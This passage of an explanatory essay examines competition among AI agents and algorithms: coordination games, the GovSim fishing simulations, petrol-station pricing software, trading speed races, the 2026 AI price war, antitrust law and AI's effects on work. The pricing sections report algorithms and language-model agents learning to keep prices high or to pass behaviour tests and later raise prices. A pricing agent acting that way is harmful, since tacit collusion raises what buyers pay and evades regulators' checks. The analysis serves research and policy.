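This conclusion credits sophistication with an effect that simple coins can produce. Level 1 requires a designer who knows C and N and sets the odds so that average demand equals capacity. The other agents don't know C, although the program uses it to interpret their forecasts. At level 5, about three or four of the seven make requests even when there is room for more. Seven fair coins would behave much the same way. The share of rounds with an overload is easy to calculate for both kinds of coin:

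| Capacity | Requests with probability C/N | Requests half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 26% | 94% |
| **2** | 32% | 77% |
| **3** | 35% | 50% |
| **4** | 36% | 23% |
| **5** | 36% | 6% |
| **6** | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, close to Johnson's C/N of 0.5, although neither kind of coin is more intelligent. The coins differ only in whether demand adjusts to capacity.

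At a capacity of 1, the level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won mostly by holding back from the resource. They won 84.2 per cent of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and Johnson presents this as individual success amid collective failure. But holding back counts as a win whenever there is an overload, so at that rate an agent that never made a request would win 91.5 per cent of rounds. Agents could win by using the resource in at most the other 8.5 per cent, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points came from holding back. An agent that holds back avoids a failed attempt, but it doesn't get to charge a car.

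The comparison between levels 4 and 5 is more reliable because both use the same models and the same random starting points. At a capacity of 2, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points. Here more sophistication helped when the resource was scarce, although Johnson's program imposed the grouping on the models.

The models had between 124 and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson argues that models this small are realistic for cheap devices without a reliable internet connection.

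### Larger models in the same game

Johnson cites Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, for evidence on more capable models. They had groups of three or four commercial language models play a similar game, and told them the capacity and the number of players. With four players and a capacity of 2, groups of larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. Four players who each decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

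Tossing fair coins is a demanding standard for players instructed to maximise their own score. A player who makes a request wins if at most one of the other three does the same, while a player who waits wins only if all three make requests. If the others toss fair coins, making a request wins half the time and waiting wins one time in eight, so each player has a reason to make requests more than half the time. If all four choose independently and with the same probability, the Nash equilibrium is for each to make a request about 65 per cent of the time. The resource then overloads in 57 per cent of rounds, slightly more than with the smaller models. Each player wins 28 per cent of rounds, compared with 31 per cent if all tossed fair coins and 50 per cent if they took turns in pairs.

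Selfish play could therefore explain the smaller models' overloads, but not all of the larger models'. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models find the same patterns in the same short history and act on them at the same time. They also acknowledge that the groups may have differed in other ways, including the personalities in their prompts. With three players and a capacity of 1, players described as cautious overloaded the resource in 25 per cent of rounds, while those described as optimists did so in 89 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that greater capability causes more overloads.

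Its groups were also very small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two or three agents are too few to show effects such as cascading changes of opinion.

### When identical agents make the same choice

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents that reason alike interfere with each other. Two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to collect eight targets within ten steps, without communicating. If both chose the same target, neither got it. In the first version, which had no randomness in the models' answers, they never finished, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both picked the most obvious target, collided, and then revised their choices in the same way.

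Randomness helps only up to a point. Two agents that draw from the same probabilities over eight targets will choose the same one at least an eighth of the time. The chance of getting through the shortest possible game of four steps without a collision is at most

7/8 · 5/6 · 3/4 · 1/2 = 27 per cent.

With some randomness, the agents finished within ten steps in 41 per cent of games. When each also predicted what the other would do, this rose to 73 per cent. But prediction lowered their success rate from 97 to 87 per cent in a second task, in which both had to choose the same target.

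The café owners whose agents all recommend Thursday have the same problem. Sharing a stock of fish is easier in this respect because everyone can safely take the same amount.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents secretly decide how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk about it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses if less than 5 tons are left. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

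If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the fish stock recovers every time and each agent has 120 tons after a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left and each ends up with 20 tons.

A single agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose one catches 20 tons in the first month while the others catch 10. The lake then has 80 tons instead of 100, and all five agents have to catch 4 tons less each in the second month to restore it. The agent that overfished gains 6 tons overall while each of the others loses 4, so the group is 10 tons worse off.

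In 2024, most models used up the resource almost immediately. The more powerful ones did better, but even GPT-4o sustained it for the full year in only 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4-turbo with 6 and GPT-4 with 1. GPT-4o's agents collected an average of 66 units each, little more than half of what they could have collected by sharing carefully.

Many of these failures were probably mistakes rather than calculated greed. When Piatti and colleagues tested the models individually, those that could work out a sustainable catch also tended to preserve the resource for longer. More competent agents therefore helped their principals, unlike in the café game. However, all five agents in a run used the same model, whereas rival firms may have agents of unequal ability. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses one model per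 group in GovSim, so that differences in ability don't create leaders or exploiters.

### Talking, and asking "what if everyone did this?"

When Piatti and colleagues prevented agents running on the four most successful models from communicating, overuse rose by 22 per cent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

Talking protected the resource less well when one agent had other goals. In a further test, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average gain fell from 66 to 35 units. In one of the successful runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

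Agreements to catch less resemble the vending machine agents' price agreement, but unlike it, they can help buyers as well as sellers because they preserve the resource. If the agents sold their fish, buyers would get 600 tons over the year with careful sharing, but only 100 tons if the agents emptied the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, a form of moral reasoning that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted about four months longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes this sentence as help for agents that may be unable to predict the long-term consequences of their actions. But the sentence also gives agents the sustainable amount, so the improvement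 may come from that number as much as from the moral reasoning.

The question is less useful when a resource has room for only some of the agents. In Mori and Johnson's four-player game, the resource overloads if everyone makes a request and goes unused if everyone waits. The players have to take turns or choose at random, and they can do neither if a rule gives them all the same definite answer.

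### Sharing without talking

Yuan and colleagues returned to GovSim in 2026 and removed the conversations and the added sentence. With ordinary reasoning, five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept the resource going for an average of about three of the twelve rounds (26.5 per cent). Together they collected 155 units, compared with the 600 that careful sharing would yield. These results don't show whether newer models are better at sharing than those of 2024, because the GPT-4o agents could talk to each other.

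Asking each agent to predict the others' choices and respond to them helped only a little, because an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first. The resource lasted for 32.2 per cent of the rounds. When the agents were instead told to work out how the group should divide the resource and then take their own share, it lasted for 85.2 per cent of the rounds and they collected 400 units, without exchanging messages.

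Understanding the problem was not enough for the agents to preserve the resource. Yuan and colleagues gave the predicting agents the same guidance on how to interpret the situation but still had them respond to their predictions, and the resource lasted only 39.1 per cent of the rounds.

The successful instructions were for each agent to think as a member of a team, which suits robots with a single owner. Competing owners would each have to choose to give their agent those instructions. In the lake example, an owner whose agent catches 20 tons in the first month still comes out 6 tons ahead if the other four help restore the stock.

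## Evidence from pricing and trading algorithms in use

Petrol stations and trading firms have competed through software for years. Most of that software is much simpler than a language model and can only set prices or send orders. Evidence from its use is still relevant to AI agents, because several of the effects in the models of competition depend on how fast sellers react and how many of them there are, whatever software they use.

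### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a public authority as it happens. The authority passes the data on to apps and websites so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol nearby, but rival stations and their software can read it too. According to trade publications, software that learns from past sales to set a station's prices became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured how margins changed when stations adopted it.

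Stations don't announce that they have bought such a program, so the researchers had to infer which ones had. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article with the same title. For each station, the team looked for the week in which each of four measures changed most abruptly: how many times a day the station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20 per cent of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software's makers were promoting it.

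The adopters' margins might have risen anyway, for example because they had better managers. To allow for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its head office supported it, a decision that shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. The estimate would be wrong if the brands that supported the software also changed their pricing policy in another way at the same time.

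The effect depended on local competition. Assad and colleagues (2021), an earlier version of the study, give these results:

| Stations in the area | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | One | No significant change |
| **Two** | One | No change |
| **Two** | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, so a driver paid 2 euros more to fill a 50-litre tank. The estimated rise in margins was 28 per cent in the first version of the study, which Assad and her co-authors released in 2020, and almost 40 per cent in the final version. The team also changed how it identified adopters between the last two versions, so the exact figure is less reliable than the finding, common to all three versions, that margins in small markets rose only if every station had adopted.

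At stations without competitors, the programs left average margins unchanged and lowered the highest prices. If the programs had merely forecast demand better, margins should have risen at those stations too. Where two stations competed, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the programs, which suggests that the programs had to learn. A station then became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, though not a price rise, so undercutting won few customers.

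Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team had identified adopters partly by their faster response to rivals. This way of identifying them can't explain the year's delay, or why nothing changed when only one of two stations adopted. The lack of change is also evidence against the theory that a single fast seller is enough to raise prices, at least in these markets.

It isn't clear whether competing stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) writes that software from one company, a2i Systems, came into wide use in Germany, so some probably did. Prices might then have risen because the stations shared a model or data, rather than because each program learned separately to avoid price cuts. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms, but they want competition authorities to take a census of the software.

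Language-model agents might take less than a year to reach high prices, since those in Fish and colleagues' experiment did so within 300 rounds. The agents were also sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so prices may depend as much on what each owner writes as on how many rivals have an agent.

### Races for out-of-date share prices

Fast responses seem to have kept petrol prices up. On stock exchanges, speed leads to a costly race, because exchanges serve whoever comes first.

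Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at 100.00, and then news makes the share worth 100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. Exchanges normally process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, the seller avoids a loss of 0.05. Otherwise, the fastest buyer gains that amount. Everyone has seen the same news and knows how to respond, so only speed matters. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

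Ordinary trading records leave out failed messages, so they don't show who lost a race to trade. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a complete set of the messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion of them, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day per company, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead.

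These races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, although the average race was worth only about £2. Firms that post offers recover what they lose in races by charging investors a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues found that race profits equalled 0.0053 per cent of the value traded outside races. Investors paid just over 0.03 per cent on average to trade immediately, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17 per cent. On a £10,000 purchase, an investor would save about 50p out of £3. Brokers' fees and taxes are extra and would not change.

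The estimate of $5 billion a year worldwide is an extrapolation. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom, then assumed that their value has the same relationship to trading volume and price swings elsewhere. The worldwide figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It excludes bonds, currencies and other assets, and is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange, collected more than ten years ago.

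### Why faster machines brought so little

In 2010 Spread Networks completed a cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By 2013 microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds, and the cable was obsolete for traders who needed to be first.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) examined what traders gained from such spending. They studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one jumped, a trader could profit by trading the other before its price caught up. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011 but remained equally profitable,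 so traders had to be much faster to make the same profit.

If ten equally fast firms race for £2, each wins 20p on average. If all ten buy faster machines, each still wins 20p on average but has to pay for the machine. A firm that keeps its old machine wins almost nothing, because being a few microseconds slower is enough to lose. Together, the firms can end up spending nearly as much on the race as the prize is worth, which economists call rent dissipation. A firm that posts offers can't reliably protect them by matching the others' speed. If it tries to cancel an offer while nine equally fast firms try to buy, it succeeds only one time in ten.

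Being faster than the others still pays. Six firms won 82 per cent of the London races, though they were also the losers in 87 per cent of cases. These six took about 80 per cent of the shares on offer in races but had posted only 42 per cent of them, so much of their gain came from everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues measured what firms gain from winning races but not what they spend to be fast enough to win. An unknown part of the 5 billion dollars therefore goes to the firms' owners, and the rest goes to engineers, exchanges and the makers of cables, chips and antennas.

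### Auctions at short intervals

Budish and colleagues blame the exchanges' rules for the race. They propose replacing continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. Orders would collect during each interval and then trade at a single price.

A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if the news came so late in an interval that only the faster firm could get its order in. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens one time in 10,000. Otherwise both orders reach the same auction and compete on price. If several firms want a share that is offered at 100.00 but is now worth 100.05, they bid the price up to nearly 100.05, so the seller loses very little even if it was too slow to cancel its offer.

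Taiwan provides the best evidence, although its stock exchange moved in the opposite direction, switching from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest shares with similar shares in South Korea. After the switch, prices moved 36.4 per cent further against the firms that had posted offers, as the theory predicts. The rest of what these firms charge, which covers their other costs and profit, fell by 10.9 per cent. Overall, investors' trading costs rose by 5.1 per cent, but in rarely traded shares the two effects cancelled out.

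The switch came just as the Covid-19 pandemic unsettled markets worldwide, and the comparison with South Korea corrects for this only if the pandemic affected both countries alike. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports the opposite result from the same switch, with more than twice as many shares on offer and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. The company earns money by posting offers to buy and sell, so it has a stake in how exchanges operate. Its findings and those of Indriawan and colleagues can't both be right about how the switch affected investors' costs.

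Exchanges have their own reason to prefer continuous trading, since they earn more when volume is higher and speed races generate trades. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch to continuous trading, even though trading had become more expensive.

Some exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions handled 7.9 per cent of European share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2 per cent a year earlier, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026). Cboe, an exchange operator, runs about four fifths of this auction trading. Its February 2026 volume briefing shows that it also holds periodic auctions on one of its American exchanges. The auctions can protect the investors who use them, but the race goes on wherever trading remains continuous.

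Language models are far too slow to compete over microseconds, but any platform that gives a job to the first agent that replies would create the same incentive to be fast. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, the customers' agents created that incentive by accepting the first offer. Such a platform could instead collect offers for a minute and present them together, a delay that would hardly matter to a customer looking for a caterer.

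### The 2026 price war among AI providers

In 2026 the companies that make language models entered a price war, with software choosing between them for customers. *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a June Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes tools that send routine tasks to cheap models and only difficult ones to expensive models. Executives who use the tools say they can cut the cost of some tasks by up to 95 per cent.

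Most of that saving doesn't require anyone to lower a price. A firm that moves 90 per cent of its work to a model that costs a tenth as much cuts its bill by 81 per cent at existing prices. Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90 per cent of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese model family. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled email and calendars as well as Anthropic's Sonnet and cost a tenth as much.

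It is much less clear how far the providers themselves cut prices. In June OpenAI was considering drastic cuts and expected Anthropic to make similar ones. By August, *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) described "crashing token prices". Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text, but token prices can mislead because a stronger model may need fewer tokens to finish a task. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses three times as many saves 70 per cent, not 90. When the Wall Street Journal compared them, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost more than 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but a customer can't work out from that what either would charge for a finished job.

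Customers benefited most, and cheap providers gained users. On Vercel, a platform through which developers use AI models, DeepSeek's share of usage rose from 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May. OpenAI and Anthropic, which stood to lose, were already spending billions of dollars a year more than they earned and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Rivalry was one of several pressures on prices. Researchers estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were only four to six months behind the best proprietary ones, so customers had good substitutes. Microsoft and Nvidia had released smaller models that are cheaper to run. OpenAI had secured computing power for far less than it would have had to pay by mid-2026, so it could cut its own prices while giving up less profit. When a price falls because costs fall, the seller's margin can stay the same, in which case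 there is no race to the bottom. An outsider would need to know the margin on each model to tell how much of the fall came from competition.

The switching tools do for firms what shopping agents do for consumers, but comparing models can still take a lot of work. Lindy's 25-person team built extensive tools of its own to check whether DeepSeek's model was good enough. A firm that can't test quality may stay with a familiar provider or pick a cheap model that does the job badly.

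### Why firms can't agree to stop

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop cutting prices, they would form a cartel, as would two café owners who agreed to reverse their price cuts of 0.20. The United States has banned such agreements since the Sherman Act of 1890, and the European Union bans them in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. These bans protect buyers, who would pay higher prices under such agreements.

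The ban on agreements between competitors can also apply when the competition they want to limit benefits buyers less. Car dealers in the Detroit area once agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some weekday evenings, as the café owners might like to do. In 1989 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, ruled that opening hours are a form of competition and that the agreement was unlawful. A federal appeals court upheld the main finding in 1992. A legislature can impose the same closing hours on everyone, and an exchange can hold auctions for all its customers, because neither measure requires competitors to agree with each other.

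High prices are usually lawful if firms haven't agreed on them. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities concentrate on communication between firms because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price. Firms may not agree to end a price war, for example. But two petrol stations that buy pricing software independently don't break the law in most countries, even if the software learns not to start price wars and their margins rise by 40 per cent.

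### Shared pricing software and the law

The legal risk is greater when one supplier's software sets prices for several competitors. Lawyers call the arrangement "hub-and-spoke" if the competitors (the spokes) coordinate through the supplier (the hub) without dealing with each other directly.

The best-known American example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023 in which plaintiffs claimed that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, mainly over the software's use of confidential data from competing landlords. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, in which RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing. It would stop the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any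 private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Landlords could keep using the software even if their competitors also used it.

In August 2025, in Gibson v. Cendyn, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by hotel guests against several Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. In the court's view, buying the same program as a competitor was not enough to break the law. The hotels were free to ignore the software's recommendations, and the guests didn't argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other or that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. California has since tightened its own rules with a law, in force since January 2026, that forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and forbids coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends.

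The Amazon case concerns an algorithm that only one firm used. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that it used a program called Project Nessie to predict which price rises other online shops would follow. The FTC says Amazon then raised those prices, kept them high once the others had followed, and earned more than a billion dollars as a result. Amazon says the program was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it dropped the program years ago. Because the FTC doesn't allege an agreement with the other shops, this part of its case relies on a broader ban on unfair methods of competition. The court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. A victory for the FTC could extend American law to cover some tacit collusion by algorithms.

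European law also requires more than parallel prices to establish collusion. The Eturas case of 2016 concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system, whose operator had sent them a message announcing a 3 per cent limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may presume that an agency which knew about the message took part in the collusion, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence to the contrary. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2023, firms are as responsible for their algorithms' prices as for their employees' decisions. But if two firms' algorithms separately learn to keep prices high, there may be no contact or common understanding to punish.

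Several proposals would close this gap. Clark and Ershov describe one in which authorities identify and ban pricing rules that make collusion more likely. Authorities could also test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if algorithms turned out to make markets more collusive, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithm hadn't contributed to it. It also suggested extending liability to the outside experts who supply the technology.

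A ban on particular pricing rules would be hard to apply to language-model agents, because their code contains no explicit pricing rule to inspect. Testing the agents' behavior would work better, but a seller that quickly matches a price cut may just be competing, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that programs can appear to punish price cuts without having learned a punishment strategy. The result would also depend on the owner's instructions, so an agent that passed the test could later keep prices high if its owner told it to protect profits.

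## Evidence on working hours, hiring and freelance work

Competing for jobs, promotions and contracts mainly takes up workers' time. Longer hours alone don't show that AI has drawn workers into a race, since people may also work longer because each hour earns more or because their employer watches them more closely. Workers are in a race only if they do more because their rivals do, and if the advantage they hope to gain cancels out. Studies of working hours rarely test either condition. Studies of job applications come closer to testing them, because economists can compare the same market before and after an AI tool is introduced.

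### Time diaries before and after ChatGPT

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used 124,385 people's diaries from the American Time Use Survey, collected between 2004 and 2023. Each person described what they did on a single day in steps of 15 minutes, and the researchers multiplied the hours worked that day by seven to estimate a week. They left out the technology sector to study industries that use AI rather than build it. The average person in the sample worked 35.2 hours a week.

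The diaries don't record who used AI, so Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how closely their tasks match what AI can do. To study the effect of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they used an existing rating of the tasks that people could do better with it. For the whole period, they made their own ranking. They had a language model score from 1 to 10 how closely each occupation's official task descriptions matched each of about 9,000 influential AI patents, then added up the scores for the previous five years. Management analysts ranked near the top, and barbers, dancers and meat packers near the bottom.

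These are the extra hours in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking, compared with one a quarter of the way up:

| Comparison | Extra work per week |
|---|---|
| **2023 against 2022, within occupations** | 3.75 hours |
| **2004 to 2023, across occupations** | 2.25 hours |
| **2004 to 2023, within occupations** | 1.15 hours |

An increase of 3.75 hours over a five-day week is 45 minutes a day, which is a lot for a technology in its first year. The estimate is based on about 8,100 diaries and is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours. The 2.25-hour figure may partly reflect differences between occupations that are unrelated to AI, since management analysts probably worked longer than barbers before AI too. The 1.15-hour figure avoids this problem because it is based on comparing each occupation with itself as its exposure to AI changed.

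People mostly cut back on relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their time on television, games and other screens hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues report that hours did not rise after ChatGPT in occupations where people already worked 45 hours or more. They conclude that AI pushes people with manageable schedules closer to their limits. But the long-hours occupations supplied only 925 diaries, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 hours to a rise of 15, so the result rules out very little.

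An occupation can rank high for exposure to AI even if few people in it have tried AI, and anything else that affected office jobs in 2023 could have lengthened their hours. The increase was larger in the states where people searched most for ChatGPT, at 5.9 hours compared with 3.9 elsewhere, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that AI was the cause. The diaries also end in December 2023, when ChatGPT could draft text and answer questions but couldn't carry out long tasks unattended, so they can't show how hours change when people have capable agents.

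### Productivity, monitoring and bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why hours might rise, one of which is that AI makes people more productive. They separated the patents likely to help workers in an occupation from those likely to replace them. In occupations that ranked high for help rather than replacement, people worked 2.8 hours a week longer than in those that ranked low, and earned more per hour. People who work longer because each hour earns them more (the substitution effect) are not doing so to keep up with competitors, and may be better off.

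Closer monitoring is another reason for longer hours. When office staff began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, many employers started tracking them with software. Jiang and colleagues studied 65 occupations that can be done from home. Weekly hours rose by 2.2 more in occupations with high exposure to AI monitoring than in those with low exposure. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such increase.

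Monitoring could also increase competition between colleagues, since contestants try harder when a ranking is more accurate. The evidence for this is weak. Hours rose with exposure to software that directs or rates staff. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant for software that helps decide whom to reward or replace, which is the kind that would matter most in a contest.

The remaining reason is that workers may get too little of AI's benefit to be able to work less. Jiang and colleagues write that hours rose most in "competitive" labour markets, meaning those where workers have little bargaining power. Hours rose less where employers competed for staff. The increase was 0.75 hours smaller where employment was spread across many firms, and 2.9 hours smaller where firms had many vacancies for each employee.

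Competition for customers had the opposite effect. Where firms had more power over their prices, the increase in hours was smaller by 0.6 or 1.55, depending on the measure, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. This is consistent with rival firms passing AI's savings on to customers and having nothing left for shorter days or higher pay. The translator whose rate per page falls by a third is in the same position. But customers gain, and firms with more exposed staff earned higher returns on their assets.

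Employees in highly exposed occupations seem to have been slightly less content. In Glassdoor reviews, they rated their employers 0.026 points lower than employees in less exposed occupations did, on a five-point scale with an average of 3.5. The difference is tiny, though one might have expected higher pay to raise the ratings. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that people were working longer to cover for coworkers who had lost their jobs.

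### Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records to study 11 occupations that AI might easily automate, including accounting, software development and customer support. According to *HireAI Platform Uses Generative AI For Staffing Challenges*, they found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of them, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. One per cent of a 37-hour week is 22 minutes, whereas the American estimate for 2023 is equivalent to almost 11 per cent.

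The two kinds of data may differ because a diary includes work that an employer's records usually miss, such as half an hour of email before bed. Danish workers may also be better able to refuse longer hours because their unions are strong. That would fit the American finding that hours rise less where workers have more bargaining power.

Chatbots saved the Danish workers 2.8 per cent of their time, or about an hour a week, but only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gains went to them as higher pay. Since recorded hours stayed the same, people must have used the saved hour to do more work or to work at a slower pace. If they did more work to keep up with colleagues who were also producing more, that competition would not appear in records of working hours.

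### Busier days

*What if AI just makes us work harder?* (Harford, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley of what technology workers did with the time that generative AI saved them. Many worked longer hours without anyone telling them to. Workers also took on tasks that had belonged to others, did small pieces of work during breaks, and kept several tasks going at once. They felt more capable while using AI, but busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

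In this account, AI made tasks easier to begin, so people began more of them, which can happen without competition. Harford compares this with presentation software, which led highly paid professionals to make poor slides themselves instead of leaving the work to designers. Observations of technology workers can't establish how common the pattern is elsewhere, or whether the same people would have become busier without AI.

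Harford suggests two ways competition could lengthen the working day. A programmer with a powerful AI agent may want to sell as much code as possible before everyone else has one and the price collapses. Alternatively, a firm may be about to dismiss nine out of ten programmers, so each tries to produce more than the rest. That would be a true race, because only one job would remain for every ten people however much code they wrote. Harford offers both as theory, and the Berkeley findings don't test them.

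Harford also points to jobs that no longer require long hours. The economist Claudia Goldin uses the term "greedy jobs" for work, such as corporate law, that pays disproportionately well for long hours and constant availability. In pharmacy and some branches of medicine, by contrast, computer systems let one professional hand over to another who is equally qualified, so a colleague who stays late has less of an advantage. Harford suggests that AI agents could handle such handovers, although most current interest is in having one person direct many agents.

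Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. If developers compete for the same users, their extra releases may mostly take downloads from each other. But the figures would look the same if the extra code was of little use or if nobody had time to test it, so they are consistent with a race among developers but don't establish that there is one.

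### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers bid by submitting a price and a short cover letter. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs between January and September 2023. The average job attracted 51 bids. At the start of the period, about one bid in 170 led to an offer.

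With so many bids to read, employers valued proposals tailored to their job. Suppose an able programmer can write one in 10 minutes, a less able one needs 30, and the better chance of being hired is worth 20 minutes of work to either. Only the able programmer will write one, so a tailored proposal is a reliable sign of ability. If AI cuts the work to one minute for both, both will send one, and the employer can no longer tell from the proposals who is more able. Economists call a sign that works this way a costly signal, an idea that goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence.

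Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern in coding jobs on the same site. They had a language model rate how well each proposal fitted the job. Before such models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Freelancers who sent tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job.

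In April 2023, the site introduced its own AI tool, which writes tailored proposals for freelancers. Employers can't see who has used it. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers soon wrote about 17 per cent of all proposals with the tool. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks, where an employer contacts a freelancer to talk privately, fell by 52 per cent. The correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared, though an earlier version of the paper reported a fall of 79 per cent.

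GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the site's tool may not have caused the whole decline. But the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened more among employers who had recently hired someone on the site, and so had more experience of proposals from before the tool. It weakened by 51 per cent among these employers, compared with 28.5 per cent among others.

These results resemble the café race. Access to the tool raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 5 per cent, although this estimate is fragile. The share of jobs that employers filled didn't change, so freelancers who won more work with the tool probably took it from others. Refusing to use the tool didn't protect freelancers, because tailoring also lost value in proposals that people wrote without it. Those who refused were much like a café owner who closes early while the neighbour stays open.

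However, the freelancers did not work harder on their proposals. In the earlier version of their paper, Cui and colleagues report that freelancers sent more than three quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of the click. In Akerlof's rat race, the assembly line speeds up when the work becomes less of a strain. But a proposal that already answers every point in the job post can't become much more tailored, so tailoring stopped working as a signal instead of requiring more effort.

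Freelancer.com included the tool in plans costing $8.95 a month or more, and sales of those plans stayed steady when it arrived. Most of the users who got the tool already had a suitable plan, so they paid nothing extra. This differs from the model of contests, in which two rivals both buy an agent that leaves them poorer.

### Who loses when the signal fails

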